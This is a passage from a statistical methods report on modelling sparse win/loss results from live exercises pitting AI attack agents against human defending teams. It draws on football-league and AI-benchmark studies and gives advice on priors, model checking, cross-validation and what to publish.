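| Addition to the model | Free coefficients |
|---|---|
| One measured feature of the pairing | 1 |
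| Tukey's product term | 1 |
| A separate slope for each agent on one feature of the teams | 3 |
| One extra dimension of ability and strength | 7 |
| A separate γ for each pairing | 15, two of which the networks use |

#### Measured features

A feature of the team alone, such as its years of experience, can improve the estimate of the team's strength, but it can't explain an interaction because it has the same effect against every agent. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) therefore uses features of the pair. For a live match, such a feature could be whether the team has trained against the agent's underlying language model.

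Their model also has a prior that pulls most unexplained interactions close to zero while letting a few stay large. They argue that ignoring interactions is most harmful with win-or-loss data, because the additive model may not recover the right average strengths even when the design is complete and balanced.

A measured feature is the most realistic option for a small exercise, provided the organisers choose it before seeing the results. Its effect must still be large to be detected, because its coefficient has a standard error of at least 0.8 logits if half of the 24 pairings have the feature.

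#### Random slopes

A random slope lets the effect of a feature vary between agents. Experience might help a team a great deal against B but hardly at all against C. In R, the formula would be:

```
win ~ scenario + experience + (1 + experience | attacker) + (1 | team)
```

The term in the first brackets gives each attacker its own ability and its own slope, so the software has to estimate two spreads and a correlation from four agents. *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016) explains that an analyst can check before collecting data whether a linear mixed model is identifiable. With a logistic mixed model, however, separation in the results can make even a carefully designed study fail.

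Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) faced this shortage of data in their study of human attackers, *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*. They counted the actions of 33 security professionals in 11 categories, which gave 363 observations, and tested whether four psychological scales predicted the counts. Their model included a random intercept for each person's overall activity, but they wrote that the sample was too small for random slopes, which would have let people differ in how they divided their activity among the categories.

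Instead, they used the scales as measured features and let their effects differ by category. All four scales had significant interactions with category, and 12 individual effects were significant. But the counts varied 3.64 times as much as the model assumed. Ignoring such excess variation normally makes standard errors too small, although Kim and colleagues write that the excess makes their tests more conservative. The usual rough correction multiplies the standard errors by √3.64, or about 1.9. With this correction, two of the four interactions would remain significant, but none of the 12 individual effects would.

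The excess variation was at least visible in this study because counts, unlike wins and losses, can vary more than the model predicts even when each cell has only one observation.

#### Several kinds of ability

An attacker could also have two or more abilities, with each team resisting them to different degrees. Mandel (1971), in *A New Analysis of Variance Model for Non-additive Data*, writes the interaction as a sum of terms, each a number for the row times a number for the column. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) uses a similar idea for contests in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. It assumes a few dimensions can approximate the whole table of win probabilities.

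Random noise can easily look like structure in these models. Mandel simulated tables of random noise and measured how much each product appeared to explain. With four rows and six columns, the first product accounted for an average of 9.85 of the 15 degrees of freedom, or about two-thirds of the apparent interaction. An analyst who fitted a second ability to a small exercise could therefore find a convincing pattern when none existed.

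Extra dimensions also need a scale. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) estimated eight capabilities for each of six AI systems from 19,535 test questions. Language models had rated how much of each capability every question demanded. The researchers began with 18 capabilities, dropped two because the raters disagreed, and merged many of the rest because questions that demanded one tended to demand others.

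They fitted each system separately and fixed every weight at 1 because, they explain, data from a single agent can't distinguish a large weight on a dimension from the agent's high capability on it. A model of many agents could estimate shared weights, but they leave that to future work.

The analyst must also decide how the abilities combine. Prunty and colleagues compare averaging, in which a strength can make up for a weakness, with a rule in which the weakest required capability limits the result. An attacker that is good at getting in but bad at avoiding detection might do well under the first rule and badly under the second. The analyst could rarely tell which rule was right from a single win or loss against each team.

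## How well have these models worked on other sparse contests?

Football leagues are the closest well-studied analogue to a live cyber exercise. Every team both attacks and defends, the venue matters, and each pair of teams meets only twice a season. Researchers have fitted attack and defence effects to league results for decades. Some recent AI evaluations use related statistical models, but the agents in those evaluations face no defenders.

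### Attack and defence in Serie A

Baio and Blangiardo (2010), in *Bayesian hierarchical model for the prediction of football results*, modelled the 1991–92 season of Serie A, Italy's top division, in which 18 teams played 306 matches. They had set out the equations a year earlier in a talk, *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for the Prediction of Football Results* (2009). Each team's goals in a match follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of separate events, and the logarithm of the expected number is a sum of effects:

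log(expected home goals) = home + attack of home team + defence of away team

log(expected away goals) = attack of away team + defence of home team

A positive defence effect here means that a team concedes more goals, so the sign convention is the reverse of that for δ. The attack effects come from one normal distribution and the defence effects from another, and the model estimates both spreads. Each set of effects sums to zero, as in the equation for live matches. Home advantage is a fixed effect that is the same for every team.

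Milan had the strongest attack, at 0.52, and Ascoli had the weakest defence, at 0.48. Home advantage was 0.21, which means 24% more goals for the home team. For Milan at home to Ascoli, the model predicts about 3.4 goals for Milan and 0.6 for Ascoli.

Most of the individual estimates were much less clear. Every team played 34 matches, but the 95% intervals excluded the league average for only three of the 18 attack effects and six of the 18 defence effects.

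### Extreme teams and mixtures

For the 2005–06 season, Baio and Blangiardo compared the real league standings with the median of many simulated seasons. The table shows two teams each from the top, middle and bottom of the standings.

| Team | Actual points | Simulated points |
|---|---|---|
| Juventus | 91 | 76 |
| Milan | 88 | 79 |
| Palermo | 52 | 51 |
| Empoli | 45 | 45 |
| Lecce | 29 | 38 |
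| Treviso | 21 | 35 |

Across all 20 teams, the standard deviation was 19 points in the real table and 13 in the simulated one. Some narrowing is expected, because the median of many seasons averages out luck. But luck over 38 matches has a standard deviation of roughly 8 points, so removing it would only reduce the 19 to about 17.5, and the model causes the rest of the narrowing. Goal differences narrowed too, with Juventus's falling from +47 to +36 and Treviso's rising from −32 to −25.

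The model pulled the very good and very bad teams too far toward the overall average, which understated real differences in the league. Baio and Blangiardo (2018) call this overshrinkage on their web page *Bayesian hierarchical model for the prediction of football results*, which has the same title as their paper. Any shrinkage somewhat distorts the estimates for unusual teams, but a single normal distribution can make this worse. If most teams are similar and a few are exceptional, the fitted spread is too wide for the ordinary teams and too narrow for the exceptional ones.

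Baio and Blangiardo's remedy was to replace the single bell curve with a mixture of several. A league might have one curve for title contenders, one for mid-table teams and one for relegation candidates. The model estimates the probability that a team belongs to each group, and pulls the team's estimates mainly toward the average of its likely group. Baio and Blangiardo report that the mixture fitted the observed results better, and they also tried it on the 2007–08 season. The better fit is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than better forecasts would be, because a more flexible model usually fits the data used to estimate it more closely.

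In an invented example, ordinary attackers have a 50% chance of beating average opposition and elite attackers have a 95% chance. The table compares the estimated chance of winning the next match under this mixture with the earlier estimates from a single normal distribution with a spread of 1.

| Record | Single normal | Mixture, 10% elite | Mixture, 1% elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win, 0 losses | 60% | 58% | 51% |
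| 4 wins, 2 losses | 60% | 51% | 50% |
| 5 wins, 1 loss | 70% | 60% | 51% |
| 6 wins, 0 losses | 78% | 88% | 64% |

If 10% of attackers are assumed to be elite, the mixture shrinks an unbeaten record less than the single normal does, and a record of four wins and two losses more. An analyst worried about missing an exceptional attacker might prefer that. But Agent A's estimate drops from 88% to 64% if the assumed elite share is 1%, and four agents are too few to determine which share is right. In a small exercise, a mixture therefore replaces dependence on the assumed spread with dependence on the assumed group sizes.

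### Forecasts in the Premier League

Bao and Booth tested a mixed model on matches that it had not yet seen. For each of 17 English Premier League seasons, they fitted it to every team's first seven home games, or about 14 games per team in total, and then predicted the other 240 matches. Their outcome was the goal difference:

home goals − away goals = μ + home strength − away strength + error

Each team has two random effects, one for its strength at home and one for its strength away. The researchers ranked the teams by the sum of the two and compared this order with the final table. The ranking was off by an average of 2.7 places, compared with about 6.7 for a random order. This comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy because the final table includes the games used to fit the model.

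A Bayesian version reduced the error to 2.5 places by using the previous season to set priors on the variances, meaning how much teams differ at home, how much they differ away, and how much results vary by luck. It carried over no information about particular teams. Variances are the hardest quantities to estimate from a small exercise, so the result is a good argument for borrowing variance estimates from earlier exercises when any exist. Modelling the opponent helped more, however. Without the away effects, the errors were 3.5 places for the ordinary mixed model and 3.1 for the Bayesian one.

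The estimates clearly contained information about the teams, but much less about who would win a given match. The ordinary mixed model predicted the right result in 47.9% of 4,080 matches, while always picking the home team would have been right in 47.3%. Part of the reason is that Bao and Booth made the model predict draws about as often as they occur, and draws are nearly impossible to pick. Its away-win predictions were right 47% of the time, compared with an overall away-win rate of 28%.

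Goals may also improve forecasts less than one would expect. Tsokos et al., in *Modeling Outcomes of Soccer Matches*, found that Bradley–Terry models of wins, draws and losses predicted about as well as a hierarchical Poisson model of scores. That is reassuring for anyone who has only wins and losses, but the data came from football leagues, where teams play many matches. Finer scores might still help when each attacker has only six matches.

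### Fifty states and a suspiciously small spread

*A comprehensive survey of the home advantage in American football* (Benz, Bliss and Lopez, 2024) covers professional, college and high-school games, including almost 1.3 million high-school games across all 50 US states. Its models estimate team strengths and home advantage together.

In many leagues and seasons, that adjustment put the estimated home advantage more than 3 points below the raw average margin for home teams. The estimate itself was under 3 points in every league. The gap is probably because better teams host more games, especially in the playoffs. In Texas, where later playoff rounds take place at neutral sites, the raw and adjusted figures were close.

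Benz and colleagues fitted each state separately in their main analysis. In a supplement, they modeled the states' trends in home advantage as draws from a common normal distribution. The estimated spread of these trends was 0.022 points per year with only the 17 smallest states, but fell to 0.006 with all 50, which they considered almost implausibly small.

The spread strongly affects the estimate for a small state such as Delaware. Delaware's separate estimate was a rise of 0.084 points per year, with a standard error of about 0.045. By the shrinkage formula, its own data would get about 19% of the weight at a spread of 0.022, but only 2% at a spread of 0.006. Estimates for the four states with the most games, which supplied 27% of all games, hardly changed.

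Benz and colleagues concluded that this kind of model may shrink estimates too much when groups differ greatly in size. Large states have precise estimates, so they strongly influence the estimated spread between states. If the large states happen to resemble one another, that spread is small, and the model pulls the small states' estimates together too. Nobody knows the true trends, though, so the conclusion that the model shrinks too much is a judgement. The states may really be alike, with the separate estimates for the small ones mostly noise.

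The same thing could happen in an exercise where three agents had each played hundreds of automated matches and several others had played only two. The three well-tested agents would largely determine how far the model pulled the other agents' estimates toward the mean.

### Footballers with few shots

Partial pooling can also work as intended and still detect very little. In *What If They Took the Shot?*, Mahmudlu, Karakuş and colleagues (2025) asked whether some footballers are better than others at scoring from the same chance. They used 35,700 shots from four leagues in 2015–16, training their models on the earlier matches and testing them on the later ones. The 1,699 players in the training data averaged about 15 shots each.

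One model used only the circumstances of the shot, such as distance, angle and the positions of the defenders. Another added a random effect for each player. The comparison used log loss, which penalises a forecast more when it gave the actual outcome a lower probability.

| Model | Log loss on later shots |
|---|---|
| Same chance for every shot | 0.32946 |
| Circumstances only | 0.26687 |
| Circumstances and player | 0.26677 |

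The circumstances helped a lot, while the player effects added almost nothing. The estimated spread between players was 0.09 logits, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.205. At that spread, even a player with 100 shots would get only about 6% of the weight on his own record. (The earlier calculations for attackers assumed a spread of 1.)

Mahmudlu and colleagues then simulated 20 players whose true scoring chances they knew. With 300 shots per player, the model correctly identified the better player in 82% of the comparisons where the true difference was more than 1 percentage point, but none of those 1,763 comparisons had a 95% interval that excluded zero. These percentages are rough because the simulation used one random seed and many overlapping comparisons. The simulated players also differed by about 0.2 logits, and attackers that differ by several logits would be much easier to tell apart.

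### A Rasch fit to 497 AI agents

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted the Rasch model to results from 497 AI agents and 5,230 tasks on 17 benchmarks. Most possible agent-task pairs never occurred, and those that did averaged 1.2 trials. Pairings were therefore as sparse as in a live exercise, although each agent and task had more results. The full collection has 415,470 results, or very roughly 800 per agent and 80 per task.

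The fitted model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.937. This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, where the score is ability minus difficulty. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every success scored above every failure.

The researchers calculated the 0.937 from the same results they used to estimate the abilities and difficulties, so it measures how well the model fits those results, not how well it predicts new pairs. The invented exercise is an extreme case, because its infinite maximum-likelihood fit has an AUC of 1 but can't rank B against C.

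Krsteski and Meyer warn that a model can have a high AUC even when its difficulty estimates are poor. When they kept the fitted abilities but gave every task the same difficulty, the AUC was still 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often whatever the task. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised it to 0.806.

AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every logit would not change it, so AUC cannot detect the kind of overshrinkage that affected the football predictions.

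Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict a task's difficulty from its description, before any agent attempted it. The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.40 for tasks left out of training and 0.23 when they left out a whole benchmark. An organiser guessing the difficulty of an entirely new network is closer to the second situation. A test of unseen pairs would instead remove some agent-task pairs before fitting, keep the other results for those agents and tasks, and then predict the missing ones.

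### A few attempts at each task

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) studies one fixed AI system that makes a few attempts at each of many tasks. It aims to predict results over many more attempts, such as the chance that the next 60 all succeed.

Each task's observed success rate, the obvious estimate to use, is very unreliable after only a few attempts. A system with a 90% chance of passing a task on each attempt will pass all of its first five attempts 59% of the time. Its observed rate is then 100%, which implies that it is certain to pass all of 60 attempts, when the true chance is about 0.2%.

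The researchers instead treat the success probabilities of all the tasks as draws from a common distribution. They model it as a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, which range from 0 to 1, and choose how many to use with a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

The test covered 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 attempts per task available. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in predicting results over 60 attempts from five attempts per task. The average covers two measures, the chance that every attempt succeeds and a score based on the chance that at least one does.

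| Data | Tasks per benchmark | Observed rates | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace (mathematics) | 30 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Math (mathematics) | 30 to 53 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 3,600 | 13.7 | 1.4 |

The criterion chose a single Beta distribution in 95% of the fits, so most of the improvement came from pooling and very little from the mixture. A single Beta distribution can already place many tasks near 0% and many near 100%, which may be why a second one was rarely needed. When the researchers had at least as many attempts as they wanted to predict, a direct unbiased estimate was more accurate than pooling on all three collections.

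Precision depended strongly on the number of tasks. On a benchmark with 30 tasks and five attempts at each, or 150 results per model, the 95% intervals covered the 80-attempt reference for all 20 models but were typically 25 to 30 percentage points wide. In one example with 3,600 tasks, the average width was under 3 points.

Tironi and colleagues also measured how much a model's accuracy depends on the wording of its instructions. With 300 answers spread over 100 wordings, their method estimated the distribution of accuracy with an average error of 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for a crossed item-response model with effects for both wordings and questions. Their method ignores differences in question difficulty, so a more realistic statistical model is not always more accurate when each level has about three results. The comparison covers only the overall distribution and does not show which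 method is better for an individual wording.

### What carries over to AI attackers and human defenders

The adjustment for opponents carries over best to contests between AI attackers and human defenders. It corrected a large error in the raw home margins and improved the Premier League rankings, and it requires only the additive equation and a connected schedule. Pooling should also improve on raw rates here, especially for competitors with perfect records, where the raw rate is most misleading.

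The precision does not carry over. The table compares the Serie A season with the invented exercise.

| | Serie A 1991–92 | Invented exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 306 | 24 |
| Recorded results | 612 goal counts | 24 wins or losses |
| Attack effects | 18 | 4 |
| Defence effects | 18 | 6 |
| Matches per attacker | 34 | 6 |
| Matches per defender | 34 | 4 |
| Meetings of each pairing | 2 | 1 |

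Both contests have very few meetings per pairing, but every Serie A team also plays many matches against other opponents. The long season also made the overshrinkage visible, because a 15-point gap between Juventus's real and simulated totals is hard to dismiss after 38 matches. With only six matches for Agent A, an analyst could not tell whether a model had pulled its estimate too far toward the average or had correctly discounted a lucky run.

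The teams in a league also all attack and defend under the same rules, and promotion and relegation tend to keep them at a similar standard, so it is natural to assume that their abilities follow a common distribution. In a live exercise, agents only attack and people only defend, so neither the four agents nor the six human teams provide information about how much the other group varies.

Taking the spread in ability from an earlier exercise, as Bao and Booth did from the previous season, is more promising for security teams than for AI agents. Teams probably differ by similar amounts from one year to the next, but agents may not. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest range suggests that a spread estimated from one generation of agents could be much too small for a group that includes the next generation.

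## How should a small live exercise be analysed and reported?

The organisers of a live exercise may not run another one for a year, so the analyst has to estimate the model and check it on the same 24 results. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) describes how applied statisticians build, fit, check and repeatedly revise a series of models in response to the data. In a small exercise, many of the patterns that prompt revisions will be noise, so the analyst should settle as much of the analysis as possible before the first match.

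### Deciding what to estimate

The analyst first has to decide what counts as the attacker. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs by AI agents on 22 benchmarks, using a many-facet Rasch model with random effects. They measured how reliably each benchmark ranks the agents:

reliability = variance of real differences / (variance of real differences + variance of error)

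Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents (a language model plus the software that runs it) but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying language models, because a model that did well with one piece of software often did worse with another. A ranking of Agents A to D likewise compares four complete agents, so a company that runs A's language model with different software can't assume that the new combination will also win.

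If attackers have a spread of 1 and six even matches each, the formula gives 60%, which is also the weight that partial pooling puts on a six-match record.

Suppose the organisers of the invented exercise want to estimate the difference in ability between each pair of agents, and each agent's chance of beating an average team on the medium network. They should write down these two goals before anyone plays.

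### The model and its priors

For match i, with i running from 1 to 24, the full Bayesian model is:

winᵢ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢ)

logit(pᵢ) = μ + α[attacker in match i] − δ[team in match i] − β[scenario in match i]

each α ~ Normal(0, τ_α)

each δ ~ Normal(0, τ_δ)

τ_α ~ half-normal(1) and τ_δ ~ half-normal(1)

μ ~ Normal(0, 1.5)

each β = b − (average of the three b's), where each b ~ Normal(0, 1.5)

In the first line, the attacker wins each match with probability pᵢ. The last line constrains the three difficulties to average zero, without estimating their spread.

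The analyst can test these priors before seeing any results by simulating the exercise. Each simulation draws two spreads, then four abilities, six strengths, an overall level and three difficulties, and uses them to generate 24 results on the real schedule. After a thousand simulations, the organisers can judge whether the simulated tables are believable. With the priors above, one side has more than a 95% chance of winning in about a fifth of simulated matches, which seems reasonable for a mixed group of agents and networks. Changing the 1.5s to 10s would raise that share to about four-fifths, so a prior that looks vague would amount to a strong belief that one side is almost certain to win most matches.

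Gelman and colleagues show the same effect in logistic regressions with 100 data points and a Normal(0, 1) prior on every coefficient. With two predictors, the simulated success rates were spread widely, but with 15 they clustered near 0% and 100%.

### Fitting the model

Programs such as Stan fit the model by simulation, running several chains that each draw plausible values for all the unknowns. The usual convergence check, R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and Gelman and colleagues recommend running the chains until it is below 1.01 for every quantity of interest. This can be difficult with small data sets, because the chains can change the abilities only slightly when the spread of the abilities, τ_α, is close to zero. Writing each ability as τ_α times a Normal(0, 1) variable often solves the problem without changing the model.

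Good convergence means only that the computer has solved the equations properly. A model could converge well even if the matches contained too little information, as when a schedule is split into two halves that never meet. A more useful test is to simulate results from known abilities and strengths, fit the model to them and see whether it recovers the known values. This quickly exposes errors such as a reversed sign on δ.

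The table's estimates for the 24 invented results come from a simpler calculation, which fixes both spreads at 1 and puts no prior on μ or the difficulties. Each agent's most probable ability then equals its actual wins minus the wins predicted by the fitted model.

| Agent | Actual wins | Expected wins | Most probable ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
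| D | 1 | 2.2 | −1.2 |

The same calculation gives strengths of 1.0 for Team 1, 0.2 for Teams 3 and 6, −0.3 for Team 4, and −0.6 for Teams 2 and 5. An average attacker would beat an average team 92% of the time on the easy network, 66% on the medium one and 19% on the hard one.

A full Bayesian fit would also average over the two unknown spreads. It produces many plausible sets of values, from which the analyst can calculate an interval for any difference or probability.

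### Comparing simulated tables with the real one

The next step is to simulate new match tables from the fitted model and compare them with the real one. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) explains, the model fits badly if the real data have features that are very unlikely in the simulated data.

The additive model estimates its effects from the agents', teams' and scenarios' totals, so it will usually reproduce those totals fairly well even when it is wrong. A better check uses a feature that the model did not fit directly, such as how often an agent had the same result against both teams in the earlier comparison of teams with identical schedules. This happened 10 times out of 12. At the most probable values above, the model predicts an average of 8.4, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so 10 is unremarkable.

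This check could detect only a very bad fit. All 12 comparisons would agree by chance about 1% of the time, so even perfect agreement would not prove that something was wrong. Low agreement would look surprising only if five or fewer comparisons agreed.

Gelman and colleagues advise choosing checks that a model is likely to fail if it would mislead on the questions that matter most. For a live exercise, one such check compares how often attackers win in a defending team's later matches with what the model predicts. Fewer wins than predicted would suggest that the defenders are learning.

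### Leaving out a pairing or a team

In cross-validation, the analyst removes some results, fits the model to the rest and predicts the missing ones.

In the invented exercise, leaving out a pairing removes a single match. Without B's loss to Team 1, the simpler calculation gives B about a 12% chance of winning that match, compared with 10% when the loss is included, so the result was close to what the other 23 matches would predict. Removing C's loss to Team 1 affects the ranking more, cutting B's lead over C from 0.4 logits to 0.1. A reader should know when a lead depends this heavily on one result.

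Leaving out a whole team instead measures how well the model predicts results against defenders absent from the data used to fit it. *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (2024) explains that leaving out single observations gives an overly optimistic estimate of this, because the other observations from the same group remain in the data.

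The analyst should predict the missing team's four results together, since they all depend on that team's unknown strength. Suppose a new team plays four otherwise even matches. If all teams were equally strong, the attackers would win all four 6% of the time. If team strength had a spread of 1, they would win all four 13% of the time, because some new teams are weak against every attacker.

Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, compared 11 ways of doing this calculation. The common shortcuts, which reuse a single fit to all the data, were often unreliable because the estimate for the missing group already reflects that group's results. Refitting the model without each group avoids this problem, but it can still give unreliable answers unless the analyst averages accurately over the missing group's possible effects. Neither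 step is difficult here, because the model needs only six refits and each team has only one strength to average over.

The six refits also give only six scores. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) suggests that the uncertainty in comparing two models then depends more on the number of groups than on the number of observations. If two models were equally good, and which one predicted each team better were a coin toss, the model the analyst favoured beforehand would still do better on at least five of the six teams 11% of the time. Leaving out teams is therefore more useful for finding a team that dominates the results than for choosing between models.

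### Refitting under other priors

The last step is to vary the priors and check which conclusions change. The table repeats the simpler calculation with three assumed spreads, each applied to both agents and teams. The final column uses a normal approximation.

| Spread | A | B | C | D | Chance that B is better than C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 64% |
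| 2 | 2.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −2.2 | 60% |

The order of the agents stays the same, and the evidence that B is better than C remains very weak. But the gap between A and D grows from 1.0 to 4.5 logits. The organisers can report the order without much worry about the prior, but they need to state which spread they assumed when they report the size of the gap.

Changing the form of the model can have a similar effect. *SecProbe* (2026), a study of coding agents on cybersecurity tasks, compared ability estimates from a two-parameter model with those from a Rasch model (rank correlation 0.96) and from a version that let agents have different strengths in different languages and types of security problem (0.98). The rankings therefore changed little, but two models can rank agents identically and still give different gaps between them.

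### Four claims about one attacker

Suppose an attacker has a logit of 1.5 against an average team on a particular network. The organisers could make four claims about it, which differ in their numbers and supporting evidence.

| Claim | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Against these six teams, on average | 80% |
| Against an average team | 82% |
| Against a new team from the same population | 78% |
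| Against defenders in general | The model gives no answer |

The first figure uses the strengths estimated above. The attacker's chance is 63% against Team 1 and 89% against Teams 2 and 5, and the average over all six teams is 80%. This claim does not require the six teams to be representative of any others.

The second figure is the logit of 1.5 converted to a probability. It gives the attacker's chance against a team of exactly average strength, which may not exist. If "average" means the average of a wider population of teams, the figure is also less certain, because with a standard deviation of 1 logit between teams, the mean of six randomly chosen teams has a standard error of 0.41 logits. Even if we knew the attacker's exact chances against those six, its chance against the population's average team could be anywhere from 67% to 91%.

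The third figure averages over all the teams that the attacker might meet. It is lower than the second because a strong team reduces the attacker's chance by more than a weak team raises it. Against a team 1 logit stronger than average, the attacker's chance falls from 82% to 62%. Against a team 1 logit weaker, it rises only to 92%. Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988) give a convenient approximation for the average:

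logit(average chance) ≈ logit against an average team / √(1 + 0.346τ²)

With a spread of 1, this is 1.5/√1.346 = 1.29, which corresponds to 78%. Averaging always pulls the chance toward 50%, so for an attacker that usually loses, the third figure would be higher than the second.

An organisation assessing its own risk should consider the range as well as the 78%, because the attacker's chance varies from 39% to 97% across the middle 95% of teams.

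AI evaluators face a similar choice with test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes mixed models for benchmark results. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider intervals because the benchmark could have contained other questions. Two language models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. Similarly, A could be clearly better than B against these six teams while the evidence about other teams remained weak.

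More matches against the same six teams would help little with that last problem. Hardy and colleagues estimated that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of their model rankings by at most 0.097, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from having tried so few pieces of agent software. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. By the same reasoning, organisers who want their results to generalise to other defenders should spend money on new teams before rematches.

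#### Why the fourth claim needs a different argument

The third claim applies only to teams like the six that took part. If those six teams came from large banks, the 24 results cannot show whether teams from hospitals or small manufacturers would do as well.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, points out that people report a score, such as winning 62% of matches, because they expect it to hold beyond those matches. For a live exercise, the justification for that expectation has to come from how the organisers recruited the teams. If they drew the teams at random from a register of security operations centres and nearly all agreed to take part, they can generalise to the register. If they took whoever was available, they need to compare the teams' staffing, experience and tools with those of the defenders they want to generalise to.

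Even with a perfect sample of teams, an exercise would also differ from real conditions because the teams know that an attack is coming during a set period, while a night shift at a real company doesn't. The exercise therefore probably underestimates the attackers' chances, but we can't estimate by how much from the match results.

### What to publish

The match table is the most important thing to publish, because anyone can use it to fit a different model. For each match it should give the agent, team, network, result, date and place in the team's order of play. The organisers should also publish:

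- how they chose the schedule, and any matches they cancelled or added
- the rule for deciding who won
- each agent's software version, instructions, tools and budget
- how they recruited the teams, and how many declined
- the estimated spreads, with intervals and the priors behind them
- the main results under at least two other priors.

The report should describe the agents' instructions and tools in detail. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), testers from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open-source models on two cybersecurity benchmarks while varying the prompts and removing some tools. They also checked transcripts for problems such as badly formed tool calls. If an agent loses a live match because it keeps mistyping its own commands, the result is weak evidence about the defenders, and readers can't see the problem from wins and losses alone.

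Others also need the code to repeat the analysis. The HiBayES software of Luettgau and colleagues keeps the data, code, fitted model and diagnostics under version control for this reason.

#### Differences and rank order

Readers will want to compare agents, so the report should give an interval for each difference between them. The table does this for the invented exercise, using the simpler calculation with spreads of 1 and a normal approximation.

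| Comparison | Difference in logits | 95% interval | Chance that the first agent is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | −1.1 to 3.1 | 83% |
| B and C | 0.4 | −1.7 to 2.5 | 64% |
| C and D | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.1 | 84% |
| A and D | 2.5 | 0.4 to 4.5 | 99% |

These figures would change somewhat in a full fit that treated the spreads as unknown. The chance that B is better than C is slightly below the 67% given earlier, which assumed every match was even.

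A leaderboard listing A, B, C, D would make the order look more certain than it is. The chance that the whole order is right is at most 64%, the probability that B is better than C, and the other two comparisons could reduce it to as little as 31%. An analyst with a full fit can calculate the figure exactly by counting how often this order occurs among the simulated sets of abilities. The organisers could then report that A is almost certainly better than D and that the exercise barely distinguishes B from C.

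Separate intervals for each agent are a poor substitute for intervals for the differences between agents. In the same calculation, the interval for the difference between A and D excludes zero, even though their separate ability intervals overlap (−0.4 to 2.8 for A and −2.8 to 0.4 for D). Many readers would conclude from the overlap that the two agents might be equally good. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists among common misreadings the belief that overlapping intervals rule out a significant difference.

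Two estimates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. If the estimates are independent and have the same standard error, their intervals stop overlapping when they are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at the 5% level when they are 2.8 apart. In a live exercise, the agents' intervals can also overlap because part of the uncertainty about each ability is uncertainty about the population average. That part affects A and D equally and cancels when we subtract one from the other.

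### Why win rates belong beside the model

The estimated ability and the win rate can differ because they measure different things. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that each rests on a different theory of capability. In classical test theory, an agent's capability is its average score on a set of tasks, and everything else is random error. In item response theory, the family that includes the Rasch model, capability is a hidden quantity that, together with task difficulty, produces the results. An evaluator who reports either number adopts its theory, usually without saying so.

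One study tested seven small open-source language models on eight tasks, such as picking out a sarcastic sentence or deciding whether a list contains an animal. Accuracy and the item response approach mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier. The item response approach also separated some models that accuracy could not, with fewer questions.

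The experiment shows that the choice of theory can change the conclusion. It can't show which theory is right, because nobody knows the models' true capabilities, and Jo and Wilson don't claim that one is better. They ask evaluators to state what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have and which sources of variation they averaged over, and to check whether the conclusions hold under another theory.

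Their third question is hard to answer in a live exercise. When they reworded the questions, the models' accuracy on a task sometimes changed by as much as 15 percentage points, and the ranking of some models reversed. An AI agent usually keeps the same instructions for every match in an exercise. The average over six matches then covers six teams but only one set of instructions, and the agent might have performed differently with slightly different wording. The statistical model's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

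Some evaluators would rather not fit a model. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that a benchmark is mainly an engineering tool, and that a simple average suits it because it is easy to compute and explain. This argument has some force for an exercise with 24 matches. Evaluators can report a win rate of 4 out of 6 without choosing a prior, and anyone can check it against the match table.

The organisers should therefore print both the win rates and the model estimates, with the number of matches and a Wilson interval beside each win rate. If the two rank the agents differently, the organisers should find out which matches caused the difference. In the shortened version of the invented exercise, the cause would be easy to see because B played only hard matches and C played only easy ones. If the schedule doesn't explain the difference, the more likely cause is the prior or a coding error, and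 the win rate is safer to quote.
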